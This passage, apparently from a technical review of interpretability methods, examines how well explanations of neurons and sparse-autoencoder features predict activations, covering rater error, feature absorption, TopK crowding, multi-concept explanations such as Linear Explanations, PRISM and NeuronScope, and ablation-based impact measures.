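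The winning version of Linear Explanations may also have benefited from using SigLIP to decide which images contain a concept, since SigLIP contributed to the final labels too. When the labels came from raters alone, its lead over the second-best method was 0.02 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B-16, and the standard errors of the individual averages were between 0.01 and 0.02. The order of the other methods is even less certain, as Describe-and-Dissect came second on ResNet-50 with raters alone and last on ViT-B-16.

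Members of the team had also developed three of the five methods, including the top two. The two language-model methods used older models, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, so their scores may not reflect what current models could do.

The low scores matter more than the order. With a correlation of 0.2, a straight-line prediction from the label would account for only 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater error lowers the scores somewhat, but even the best single concept left most of these neurons' activity unexplained.

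### Errors by the simulator or the rater

The result of every prediction test depends on both the explanation and the predictor. If a rater makes random errors at a rate *e*, and the true coverage is *c*, the measured coverage averages *c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*e*. With the 13% error rate from the crowdsourced study, an explanation that covers every activating case would appear to cover only 87%. "Skiing", with a true coverage of 40%, would appear to cover 43%, because raters would wrongly accept some of the dogs. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct the measured figure by subtracting *e* and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*.

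That correction works only for random errors. GPT-3.5's trouble with spelling, for example, affected a particular kind of explanation, and repeating the test would have repeated the mistake. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude score the same descriptions twice, average balanced accuracy was 0.810 the first time and 0.811 the second. Claude was consistent on average, but it could have misread some descriptions the same way both times.

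The risk is greater when one model both writes and tests an explanation, since it may interpret a vague phrase in a way that other readers would not. EleutherAI found that the size of the scoring model affected scores even when the explanation stayed the same, so scores from different scoring models are not directly comparable.

Human experts make systematic mistakes too. One expert in the DECODE study read the models' explanation of a feature, "missing", before looking at the texts that activated it. The expert found few matches and rejected the explanation, but accepted it after looking more closely and seeing that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted".

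A low score can also be misleading when a feature is easier to describe by its effect than by its inputs. EleutherAI found a feature that activates on many different function words and punctuation marks with no obvious pattern, but promotes words such as "she" and "her" as the next token. An explanation that mentions only this effect would be correct, but to predict the feature's activations from it, a simulator would have to work out where in a text the model is likely to produce such a word.

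## Features that stay silent on inputs they seem to describe

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a sparse autoencoder feature is active on 300 of them and on nothing else. An analyst who reads all 300 activating cases will find a harmful request every time, so the explanation "harmful requests" has perfect coverage. But the feature is inactive on the other 700 harmful requests, so the explanation's precision, the share of inputs fitting the explanation on which the feature is active, is 0.30.

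Reading more activating cases can't reveal this, because they exclude the silent ones. A second feature might be active on all 1,000 requests, and if the first feature's 300 are a typical mix, samples from the two would look the same. Yet an alarm built on the first feature would miss 70% of harmful requests. Tian and colleagues use a harmful-request feature to explain why the difference matters. If the feature is active on every harmful request, studying it can show how the model handles such requests in general; otherwise, the analyst learns only about the requests that activate it.

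To find the silent cases, an analyst needs inputs chosen for their content, like those in the audit of GPT-2 XL. A feature can also be silent on a request that the model has detected as harmful, because the feature belongs to the autoencoder and not to the model.

### New texts modelled on the activating cases

Tian and colleagues work directly from examples, so a poor explanation can't be to blame when a feature is silent:

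1. Run the model on two million tokens of text and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten have the highest activations, and a weighted draw that favours stronger activations supplies the other five. Each snippet includes up to ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
2. Show the snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. Ask for new texts that keep what the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways, and test ten of them. The prompt contains no description of the feature.
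3. Run the original model on the ten new texts and count how many activate the feature. If seven do, its sensitivity is 0.7.

In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this happened because some descriptions were too general.

The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million features from GemmaScope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the study's filters, and most were highly sensitive. But among the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was 0.24, so a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature activates reliably on the inputs it seems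 to describe.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one feature's sensitivity. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. But chance can't explain the overall result. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would score 0.5 or less.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, raters compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with examples that did activate it. They called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They also called 83% of 24 real activating texts, mixed in without labels, "indistinguishable". This is good evidence that most of the failures weren't due to bad writing, although 24 is a small comparison group and at least one of the researchers helped with the rating.

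Still, the feature may not be erratic. It might respond to a detail of wording or context that the raters missed when they couldn't tell the new texts from the examples. But an analyst who reads the same examples will probably miss that detail too, and will write an explanation that wrongly predicts activation on the new texts.

### What the filters remove, and the effect of width

The 6% figure applies to a minority of features. The study left out features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in the two million tokens, and features that were silent on more than a tenth of their own snippets after these were shortened. In the comparison of GemmaScope autoencoder sizes, these filters removed 51% of features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. The remaining features activate more often and are probably simpler, since a feature that depends on a long context is likely to fail the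 second filter.

Some generated texts were also unfair tests. In about 30% of all generated texts, at most five tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and these texts failed to activate it more often than others did. Eight features had a high interpretability score but a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have scored zero because their texts began with the word meant to activate them. The sensitivity score also ignores activation strength, so a barely active feature counts as a success.

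Autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity. The averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million, so the share of similar texts that failed to activate a feature roughly doubled. The decline remained when the researchers changed the filter cut-off or adjusted for how often features were active. It also appeared in smaller autoencoders of seven different designs.

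A wider autoencoder usually reconstructs the model's activations more accurately and offers finer distinctions, but explanations of its features are more likely to predict activation where there is none. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a model by building ever larger autoencoders.

### When a more specific feature is active instead

Some of these gaps have a known cause. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that training an autoencoder to keep few features active can silence a general feature wherever a more specific one applies. They call this feature absorption.

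An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations by adding together one fixed direction for each active feature, scaled by that feature's activation. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both features could be active on "short", since it starts with S. The autoencoder could instead include the "starts with S" direction in the direction for "short" and leave the general feature silent on that word. Both solutions rebuild the same activations, but the second uses one active feature instead of two. Training rewards both accuracy and having few active features, so it favours the second solution.

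The researchers isolated the cause in a small simulation. They created artificial data from four known concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, and trained an autoencoder with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the 5% concepts occur only together with the 25% concept. The feature for the 25% concept went silent whenever that 5% concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have covered. The features for the other two concepts didn't change.

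The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of one GemmaScope autoencoder looks like a "starts with S" feature and separates words that start with S from other words fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which is active on variants of that word, activates instead. Feature 1085 points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on the words that activate it, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the rebuilt activations.

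The model can still identify S as the first letter of "short". When the researchers set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part of feature 1085's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 carried the information missing from feature 6510, so feature 6510's failure to activate is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

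Feature splitting is a milder effect than absorption, in which a concept divides into recognisable parts. In another autoencoder, one feature is active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". An analyst can find both and describe them together. With absorption, the general feature seems to cover the whole concept, but the tokens it misses activate various features with other names.

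To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a word's first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for words that the classifier got right but that activated none of the features for that letter. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling answer and pointed partly in the letter's direction. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases in which several features share the missing direction or the general feature is only weakly active. It also can't be used in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

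First letters are convenient to study because the right answer is always known. Absorption may not be as common for a concept like "harmful request", although the mechanism requires only that one concept always implies another. For example, a general feature for harmful requests could fail to activate on all requests about explosives because a separate explosives feature includes the "harmful" direction.

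The sensitivity test could easily miss such a gap. If absorption silenced a general feature on 1% of the inputs that fit its description, ten new texts would include one of those inputs only about 10% of the time. A better check is to test the feature on each subtype of the concept. Where the feature is silent, the analyst can look for a more specific feature that is active instead.

Absorption was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features. It may explain part of the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in wider autoencoders, where more specific features are available to replace general ones. Chanin and colleagues tried different widths and numbers of active features, but none eliminated absorption.

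### Silence after a change of wording

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied another reason for silence in TopK autoencoders. These autoencoders give every feature a score on each input, keep the *k* highest scores and set the rest to zero. A kept feature is active only if its score is positive, so a feature can go silent because its own score has dropped to zero or because at least *k* other features score higher.

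The researchers asked GPT-4o to paraphrase texts, checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the same meaning, and measured how often a feature active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. They trained autoencoders for GPT-2 with three widths and three values of *k*, which they call the active budget. The table gives the average sensitivity of features the study calls rare, meaning those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs.

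| What changed | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising the budget from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while average sensitivity differed by at most 1.9 points across widths. In a separate comparison where width and budget rose together, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, but it stayed above 0.95 for features active on at least half of inputs.

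Features seem to stay silent because scores are crowded near the cut-off. The last feature kept and the first one rejected had nearly equal scores on about 10% of inputs with a budget of 32, and on 54% with a budget of 128. When scores are this close, a small change in wording can reverse their order. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. The pattern was the same in a public autoencoder that uses a separate threshold for each feature instead of a ranking, where 62% of the closest and 1.5% of the farthest dropped out. An analyst who tests only paraphrases of the top activations will therefore overestimate how reliable a feature is.

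The result for *k* is hard to reconcile with the two earlier studies. Tian and colleagues found that, at a fixed width, autoencoders with more active features were more sensitive on average, and Chanin and colleagues found that they showed less absorption. These effects could coexist, because a larger *k* leaves room for both a general and a specific feature but also admits many features whose scores barely qualify.

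The studies also measured different things. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a text before computing the features, although their autoencoders had learned mainly from single tokens. A feature that is active on one word may disappear in that average for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Their "rare" features aren't especially rare, because the study's averages leave out features active on fewer than 0.5% of inputs. In the largest autoencoder, that excludes about 8,800 of the 11,892 features that were ever active. The evidence that features near a cut-off are fragile is stronger than the evidence that a larger budget makes features less reliable in general.

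### Silence after adding an adjective

Unlike a paraphrase, which should preserve meaning, an adjective adds to it. If features worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". To test this, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026) added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns in sentences like "This is a shovel" and compared the features active on the noun before and after.

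Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features went silent. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The pattern was broadly similar in all the models tested, which had up to 27 billion parameters. In artificial data built from known, independent concepts, wide enough autoencoders mostly kept both concepts' features when two concepts were combined. Autoencoders therefore aren't bound to fail this test, except for TopK autoencoders, in which each new feature has to replace an old one when all *k* places are full.

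To see what happened to the lost features, Bolik and colleagues applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers. About 80% of these previously active features now had scores close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. The evidence for these features had faded, and they did not seem to be actively suppressed.

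Absorption could explain some of this, since "yellow shovel" might activate a more specific feature instead of a general one. The researchers doubt that it is the main cause, because the losses were similar in Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained so that a small first group of features can rebuild the activations on its own. This tends to keep general features active. But all the Gemma autoencoders in the study were Matryoshka autoencoders, and the ordinary ones were for other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

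The 20% to 60% loss counts every feature active on the noun, whatever it stands for, so it doesn't measure how much of "shovel" the autoencoder lost. For example, the noun comes directly after "a" in the original sentence but not in the longer one, so a feature for nouns that directly follow an article should go silent. The lost features also had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that remained. The study is strong evidence against treating a set of active features as a checklist of properties, but weaker evidence that any particular explanation is wrong. To show that, an analyst would have to test the explained feature itself, for instance by checking whether a "tools" feature is still active on "rusty old shovel".

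### What the repairs cost

The simplest way to reduce crowding in a TopK autoencoder is to lower *k*, but this makes the reconstructed activations less accurate. At the largest width, lowering *k* from 128 to 32 raised Huang and colleagues' reconstruction error by about half, from 0.89 to 1.35.

They also tried adding penalties during training while keeping the budget at 128. A "global margin" penalty widens the gap between kept and rejected features on every input. A "paraphrase consistency" penalty encourages similar sets of active features for a text and its paraphrase. "Rank stabilization", the method they recommend, applies only when a feature active on the original text does not, on the paraphrase, score clearly above the features just below the cut-off. In the table, "live" features are those active on at least one input.

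| Training | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Global margin | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

The global margin made the cut-off less crowded, but it quadrupled the error, left almost a quarter of the live features permanently inactive, and lowered sensitivity. Rank stabilization barely increased the error or the number of permanently inactive features. It raised sensitivity by 12.3 points on the texts used to choose its settings, but by only 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, on paraphrases that weren't used to choose them. Even with rank stabilization, rare features failed to activate on nearly half of those paraphrases.

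The gain may also be less useful than it looks. In a separate check, rare features active on a text were also active on 69% of its paraphrases and on 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. Rank stabilization raised these figures by 6.5 and 5.5 points, so most of the improvement could come from features being active more widely rather than tracking meaning better. The method also trains on the same kind of averaged activations that the test uses, so the gain might not carry over to single tokens.

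Results on other models were weaker. In a Qwen model, where the cut-off was crowded, rank stabilization raised sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946, but the share of live features fell by one percentage point. In Gemma 2 9B, where the cut-off was much less crowded, sensitivity did not improve, going from 0.647 to 0.639.

Matryoshka training is meant to reduce absorption, which rank stabilization doesn't address. But Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders also became less sensitive as they got wider.

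## Explanations with several parts

Some explanations leave cases out only because they are a single phrase. The invented neuron is active on 400 images of skiing and 350 of dogs, so changing "skiing" to "skiing or dogs" raises coverage from 0.40 to 0.75. Several methods therefore describe one neuron with more than one concept. They differ in which activating cases the concepts are meant to cover and in the rule for when to stop adding concepts.

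### A weighted sum of concepts

Linear Explanations, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, describes an image neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. It fits the sum to the neuron's activations on all the images, not just the strongest ones:

1. Build a table *P* with a row for each concept and a column for each image. The entry *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that image *j* shows concept *i*. These probabilities come from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, adjusted to match known labels. The SigLIP version uses about 8,400 concepts.
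2. Give every concept a weight by sparse regression. This minimises the squared difference between the weighted sum and the real activation, totalled over all training images, plus a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to zero.
3. Pick a few concepts by greedy search. In each round, try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, refit the sum with each, and keep the one that gives the highest correlation on separate validation images. Stop at ten concepts, or when no candidate raises the correlation by more than 0.02.

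The predicted activation for an image *x* is *s*(*x*) = *w*₁*P*(*c*₁|*x*) + *w*₂*P*(*c*₂|*x*) + …, where each *c* is a chosen concept and each *w* is its weight. The published formulas also include a constant. For example, the formula for one ResNet-50 neuron is 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44. The table shows its results for four imaginary photographs with made-up probabilities.

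| Photograph | Seafood | Crustacean | Wind instrument | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked lobster | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 7.49 |
| Live crab | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Oboe | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.56 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

For the lobster, the calculation is 4.02 × 0.9 + 3.81 × 0.9 + 0.44 = 7.49. CLIP-Dissect labels the same neuron "lobster", which leaves out the oboe. Network Dissection labels it "hand", perhaps because people in the photographs are holding lobsters or instruments.

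The weights for "seafood" and "crustacean" don't measure separate roles, because the concepts overlap and a lobster gets both weights. The version based on dataset labels gives this neuron the formula 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47, which predicts only 2.92 for a lobster. Oikarinen and Weng attribute such differences to the two versions' different probability tables, so an analyst shouldn't compare weights between them.

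A weighted sum also can't represent a neuron that responds to crustaceans only when they are on a plate. And because the search tries the concepts with the highest weights, it is unlikely to include a concept that lowers the activation. The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas can express both patterns, using AND for the first and NOT for the second.

### How much the extra concepts add

To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng had a different SigLIP model estimate which concepts appear in 10,000 new images, and compared the predicted activations with the real ones. Linear Explanations had a mean correlation of 0.38 on ResNet-50, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method they tested. It also scored highest on four other networks, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.50. Part of the lead came from using related models to write and test the explanations. When a model from another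 family estimated the concepts, the ResNet-50 correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.17.

A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so explanations with several concepts still leave most of that variation unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng think this is largely because many neurons have no simple explanation, though they say weaknesses in the explanations and the simulator may contribute.

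The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues also scored a version of the explanations limited to one concept, which helps to separate two sources of improvement. That version scored 0.24 on ResNet-50, so choosing a better single concept accounts for about 0.05 of the gain over CLIP-Dissect, and adding three or four more concepts accounts for about 0.14. Extra concepts added less on the image network ViT-B-16, where one concept scored 0.30 and the full explanations, with 1.8 concepts on average, scored 0.35.

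All these scores come from automatic simulation. The human raters in the same study saw only one-concept explanations, so their preference for Linear Explanations isn't evidence that the extra concepts help.

The greedy search does little for accuracy, since keeping the five concepts with the highest weights also gave a correlation of 0.38 on ResNet-50. The search is useful mainly because it chooses a different explanation length for each neuron.

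Its stopping rule can still leave out weak activations. Suppose the invented neuron is active on every dog image. "Skiing" alone has a correlation of 0.86 with the neuron's activations. Adding "dog" raises this to 0.89, which passes the 0.02 threshold. Even if a third concept described all 250 remaining activating images, it would raise the correlation by only 0.013, so the search would reject it. The final explanation would leave out a quarter of the activating images, even though the method had fitted its weights to every image.

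### Sorting a neuron's strongest texts

For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions of one neuron:

1. Average the neuron's activation over each text excerpt, and take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of these averages.
2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five groups with K-means.
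3. Show a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 20 excerpts in each group with the highest activation, mark the most active tokens, and ask for a short description.

La Rosa and colleagues used K-means to group activations by strength. PRISM groups texts by meaning, so it can separate two equally strong triggers. However, it always produces five groups, even for a neuron with one trigger, so it also measures how similar the five descriptions are and treats low similarity as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic.

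This sign can be misleading. Suppose a neuron responds to commas, and its excerpts happen to come from recipes, match reports and contracts. K-means could group them by topic, and the language model might then describe the topics instead of the commas. Marking the active tokens makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Different descriptions can also overlap. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM's descriptions include personal experiences and indefinite articles, and the phrase "an experience" fits both.

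To score a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score, called AUC, is the chance that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a text from a random control set does. A score of 0.5 means the description is no better than guessing. The table gives results for 60 GPT-2 XL neurons.

| Descriptions used | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
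| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's 2023 explanations, one per neuron, scored 0.64. PRISM scored 0.85, but that counts only the best of its five descriptions of each neuron, and the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons scores 0.65. The average PRISM description is about as good as OpenAI's. Subtracting the best description leaves an average of 0.60 for the other four, compared with 0.49 for the borrowed ones. The other four therefore carry some information about the neuron, but much less than the best one.

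A more serious limitation is that this score, like others based on generated texts, is closer to a measure of precision than of coverage. The main reason for writing five descriptions is to cover more of the inputs that activate the neuron, but the score doesn't measure how many they cover together.

Because of the same problem, a test on weaker activations can't measure how well PRISM describes them. When PRISM drew its excerpts from the lowest quarter of activations instead of the top, the best-of-five score fell to 0.69, which the paper interprets as a decline in description quality. But texts typical of the lowest quarter should activate the neuron less than most random texts, so an accurate description of them should score well below 0.5.

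### Refining several descriptions against measured activations

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron and use measured activations to improve the wording:

1. Hypotheses: GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible cue.
2. Decomposition: GPT-4o splits these explanations into sentences that each state one condition for activation.
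3. Clustering: an algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one to represent each group.
4. Refinement: GPT-4o sees the earlier wordings of a condition with their scores and proposes eight new ones. A separate model scores each wording by simulation. The process keeps the best wording and repeats up to five times.

The researchers tested three language models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers. The table shows their results averaged over the layers.

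| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Refinement improved the average score in all 12 layers, but some of the gain may come from selection. The paper describes held-out texts for scoring the candidate wordings but no separate set for the final scores. If the same texts were used for both, picking the best of up to 40 candidates would favour wordings that suit those texts by chance.

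Liu and colleagues report scores for only one baseline, NeuronScope without its refinement step, which produces the same number of descriptions as the full method. These scores therefore don't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one. The paper also compares NeuronScope with an outside method that writes a single description, but only through examples.

The number of descriptions isn't a reliable count of a neuron's triggers. For example, the outside method describes one Llama neuron as responding to certain US cities, including Corvallis and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. The third includes nearly everything in the first two, so they are mostly unnecessary if it is right, and adding it lowers the precision of the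 whole explanation if it is wrong.

The process can also lose a possible trigger. For another Llama neuron, one of the first hypotheses was that it activates on words such as "calculate" and "compute". The six final descriptions overlap considerably and cover symbols, comments and faulty or unfinished code, but none mentions calculation.

NeuronScope defines a neuron's behaviour by the texts that activate it strongly and looks for several concepts within that set. PRISM's main experiments use only the top 1% of excerpts. Both methods can find several triggers of similar strength, but they are likely to miss one that activates the neuron only weakly, such as dogs for neuron 136. Like a one-part explanation, an explanation with five parts can therefore still be partial because it covers only the inputs that activate the neuron strongly.

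### Completeness and readability

Adding concepts can make an explanation more complete, but also harder to use. La Rosa and colleagues divide a neuron's activations into five ranges and explain each with up to three concepts, so a single neuron can have 15. Oikarinen and Weng find such explanations hard to understand because the concepts interact in complicated ways. They argue that a weighted sum of far fewer concepts can be about as complete.

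The objection is reasonable, but an analyst doesn't have to read all 15 concepts at once. An analyst interested in strong activations can read just the three concepts for the highest range. In ResNet-18, the formula for the lowest range is usually a generic colour label, which the analyst can ignore.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared explanations of different lengths by automatic simulation. In the table, INVERT's longer version joins dataset classes with logical operators.

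| Method | Concepts per neuron | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| INVERT, longer formulas | More than 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Compositional Explanations | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Linear Explanations with SigLIP | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

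A single concept from Linear Explanations predicted activations better than 15 concepts from the clustered method. For INVERT, longer formulas raised the correlation on one network and lowered it on the other. More concepts don't guarantee better predictions, partly because the methods choose concepts to maximise different scores.

The comparison is less fair to the two compositional methods than to the others. Their labelled concepts lack many of the animal species that these ImageNet neurons respond to, and the methods need a map of activations, whereas the ViT neurons output a single number. The table is good evidence that the choice of concepts matters, but these mismatches make it weak evidence against dividing activations into ranges.

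Longer formulas can also raise an overlap score without adding much insight. La Rosa and colleagues warn that extra length can artificially raise intersection over union, and recommend reporting several measures together. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that its estimate of the best achievable score would approach 1 if formula length were unlimited. It treats three concepts as a typical maximum because long explanations wouldn't help the reader.

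Making an explanation longer can easily raise its score. Suppose an explanation has an intersection over union of *J*, and an analyst adds another concept with OR. The score rises if the neuron is active on more than *J* ÷ (1 + *J*) of the cases the new concept adds. For "skiing", *J* is 0.36, so the new concept helps if the neuron is active on more than about 27% of the added images. At Mu and Andreas's mean score of 0.059 for single concepts, a new concept could raise the score even if the neuron were inactive on 94% of the pixels it added.

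The added concept may still be meaningful. Mu and Andreas count only the top 0.5% of activations, so an unrelated concept would match about 0.5% of the time, and 6% is well above that. But a reader who sees the concept in the formula would expect the neuron to respond to it much more often.

Longer explanations also cost more to check. In the crowdsourcing study, ratings of one concept for one neuron cost $0.72. If raters judged each concept separately on the same number of images, five concepts would cost $3.60 and 15 would cost $10.80.

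None of these comparisons tests how well people can use a long explanation. In PRISM's human check, a single co-author labelled the text groups for six units and rated how varied the labels were. How many concepts a reader can handle is still mostly a matter of judgment.

One compromise is to keep the explanation short and report the coverage after each concept. For the invented neuron, an analyst could write "skiing (40%), skiing or dogs (75%), remainder unexplained". If the remaining 250 images needed ten more concepts, each would add only 2.5 percentage points on average. The explanation is still partial, but readers can see how much it leaves out.

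### Whether a different unit needs fewer parts

Researchers can explain different units, such as sparse autoencoder features, instead of writing longer explanations of neurons. If each feature stands for one concept, one phrase should be enough to explain it.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested a version of this idea with 481 participants. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of non-negative amounts of shared patterns, called dictionary elements. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten elements from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the element that was most often the strongest.

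The task was similar to the one Zimmermann and colleagues used. Participants saw nine strongly activating images and a contrasting set of nine, and chose between two new images. Each participant judged either neurons or dictionary elements. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed only by noticing that the two sets showed different kinds of object. The later experiments reduced this problem by matching the object categories in the two sets.

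| Experiment | Correct choices, neurons | Correct choices, dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, categories not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People recognised dictionary elements more easily than neurons in all three experiments, and matching the categories increased the difference on ResNet-50. They also did better on elements from deeper layers, while the trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These results are good evidence that the images that strongly activate one of these elements have more in common than the images that strongly activate a neuron.

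The study is weaker evidence that explanations no longer need several parts. It used only strongly activating images, so an element might still respond to something else at lower activations. It also tested only one of the ten elements learned for each neuron, and a full account of the neuron might need several of them, each with its own description.

The direct evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier test from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which one author rated 162 units from a language model using examples from across their activation ranges. The rater found the autoencoder features much easier to interpret than the neurons, but one person's ratings are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

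*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also has evidence on both sides. The five descriptions of a GemmaScope feature were more alike, on average, than those of units from the other models, as expected if each feature has a single meaning. But the GemmaScope descriptions predicted activation poorly, with an average AUC of 0.43, compared with 0.65 for GPT-2 XL neurons and 0.52 for Llama neurons. Even the best of each feature's five descriptions averaged only 0.54.

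The low scores may be partly due to how the test handles inactive features. Under PRISM's formula as printed, a comparison succeeds only when the text written for the description activates the feature more than the control text does, so ties count as failures. If a feature were inactive on 60% of both kinds of text, 36% of the pairs would tie at zero, and an unrelated description would score 0.32 instead of 0.5. The low scores also come from a comparison across different models, so they can't isolate the effect of changing the unit.

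Autoencoders can also create the opposite problem by spreading one concept across several features. With absorption, as in the "starts with S" example, an analyst may be able to describe each feature in a short phrase but still need a list of features to cover the concept.

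## What interventions show about a neuron's effect on the whole model

Even if an explanation correctly predicts all of a neuron's activations, an analyst can't learn from it how those activations affect the model's output. Later layers multiply each activation by weights, add the contributions of other neurons and apply nonlinear functions, so the same activation can affect the output a great deal on one input and hardly at all on another.

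Suppose an image classifier is choosing between two classes, and a neuron adds half its activation to the correct class's lead. On a photograph of skiing, the neuron has an activation of 4, and the correct class leads by 10. Setting the neuron to zero cuts the lead to 8, which barely changes the classifier's probabilities. On a photograph of a dog, the activation is only 1, but the correct breed leads by just 0.2. Setting the neuron to zero turns that lead into a deficit of 0.3, and the classifier picks the wrong breed. A classifier's error is usually measured by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. By that measure, removing the weak activation has almost 900 times the effect of removing the strong one.

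A neuron can also track a concept perfectly without affecting the output, because later layers may not use it or other neurons may carry the same information. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* therefore separates concepts that a neuron encodes from concepts that the model uses. Observation can reveal which concepts a neuron encodes, but to find the ones the model uses, an analyst has to intervene by changing the neuron's activation while keeping the input the same.

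### Top Impact

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero or its average. Oikarinen and Weng used ablation to zero to ask how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. For each image, they compared the intact network with the ablated one in two ways:

- The change in accuracy is 1 if only the intact network classifies the image correctly, −1 if only the ablated network does, and 0 otherwise. They divide this by the number of images that the intact network classifies correctly.
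- The change in loss is the intact network's loss on the image minus the ablated network's loss. They divide this by the intact network's total loss on all images.

The neuron's impact on an image, *I*, is the change in accuracy minus the change in loss, divided by two. It is positive when the neuron helps. Top Impact is then the share of the total that comes from the most strongly activating images:

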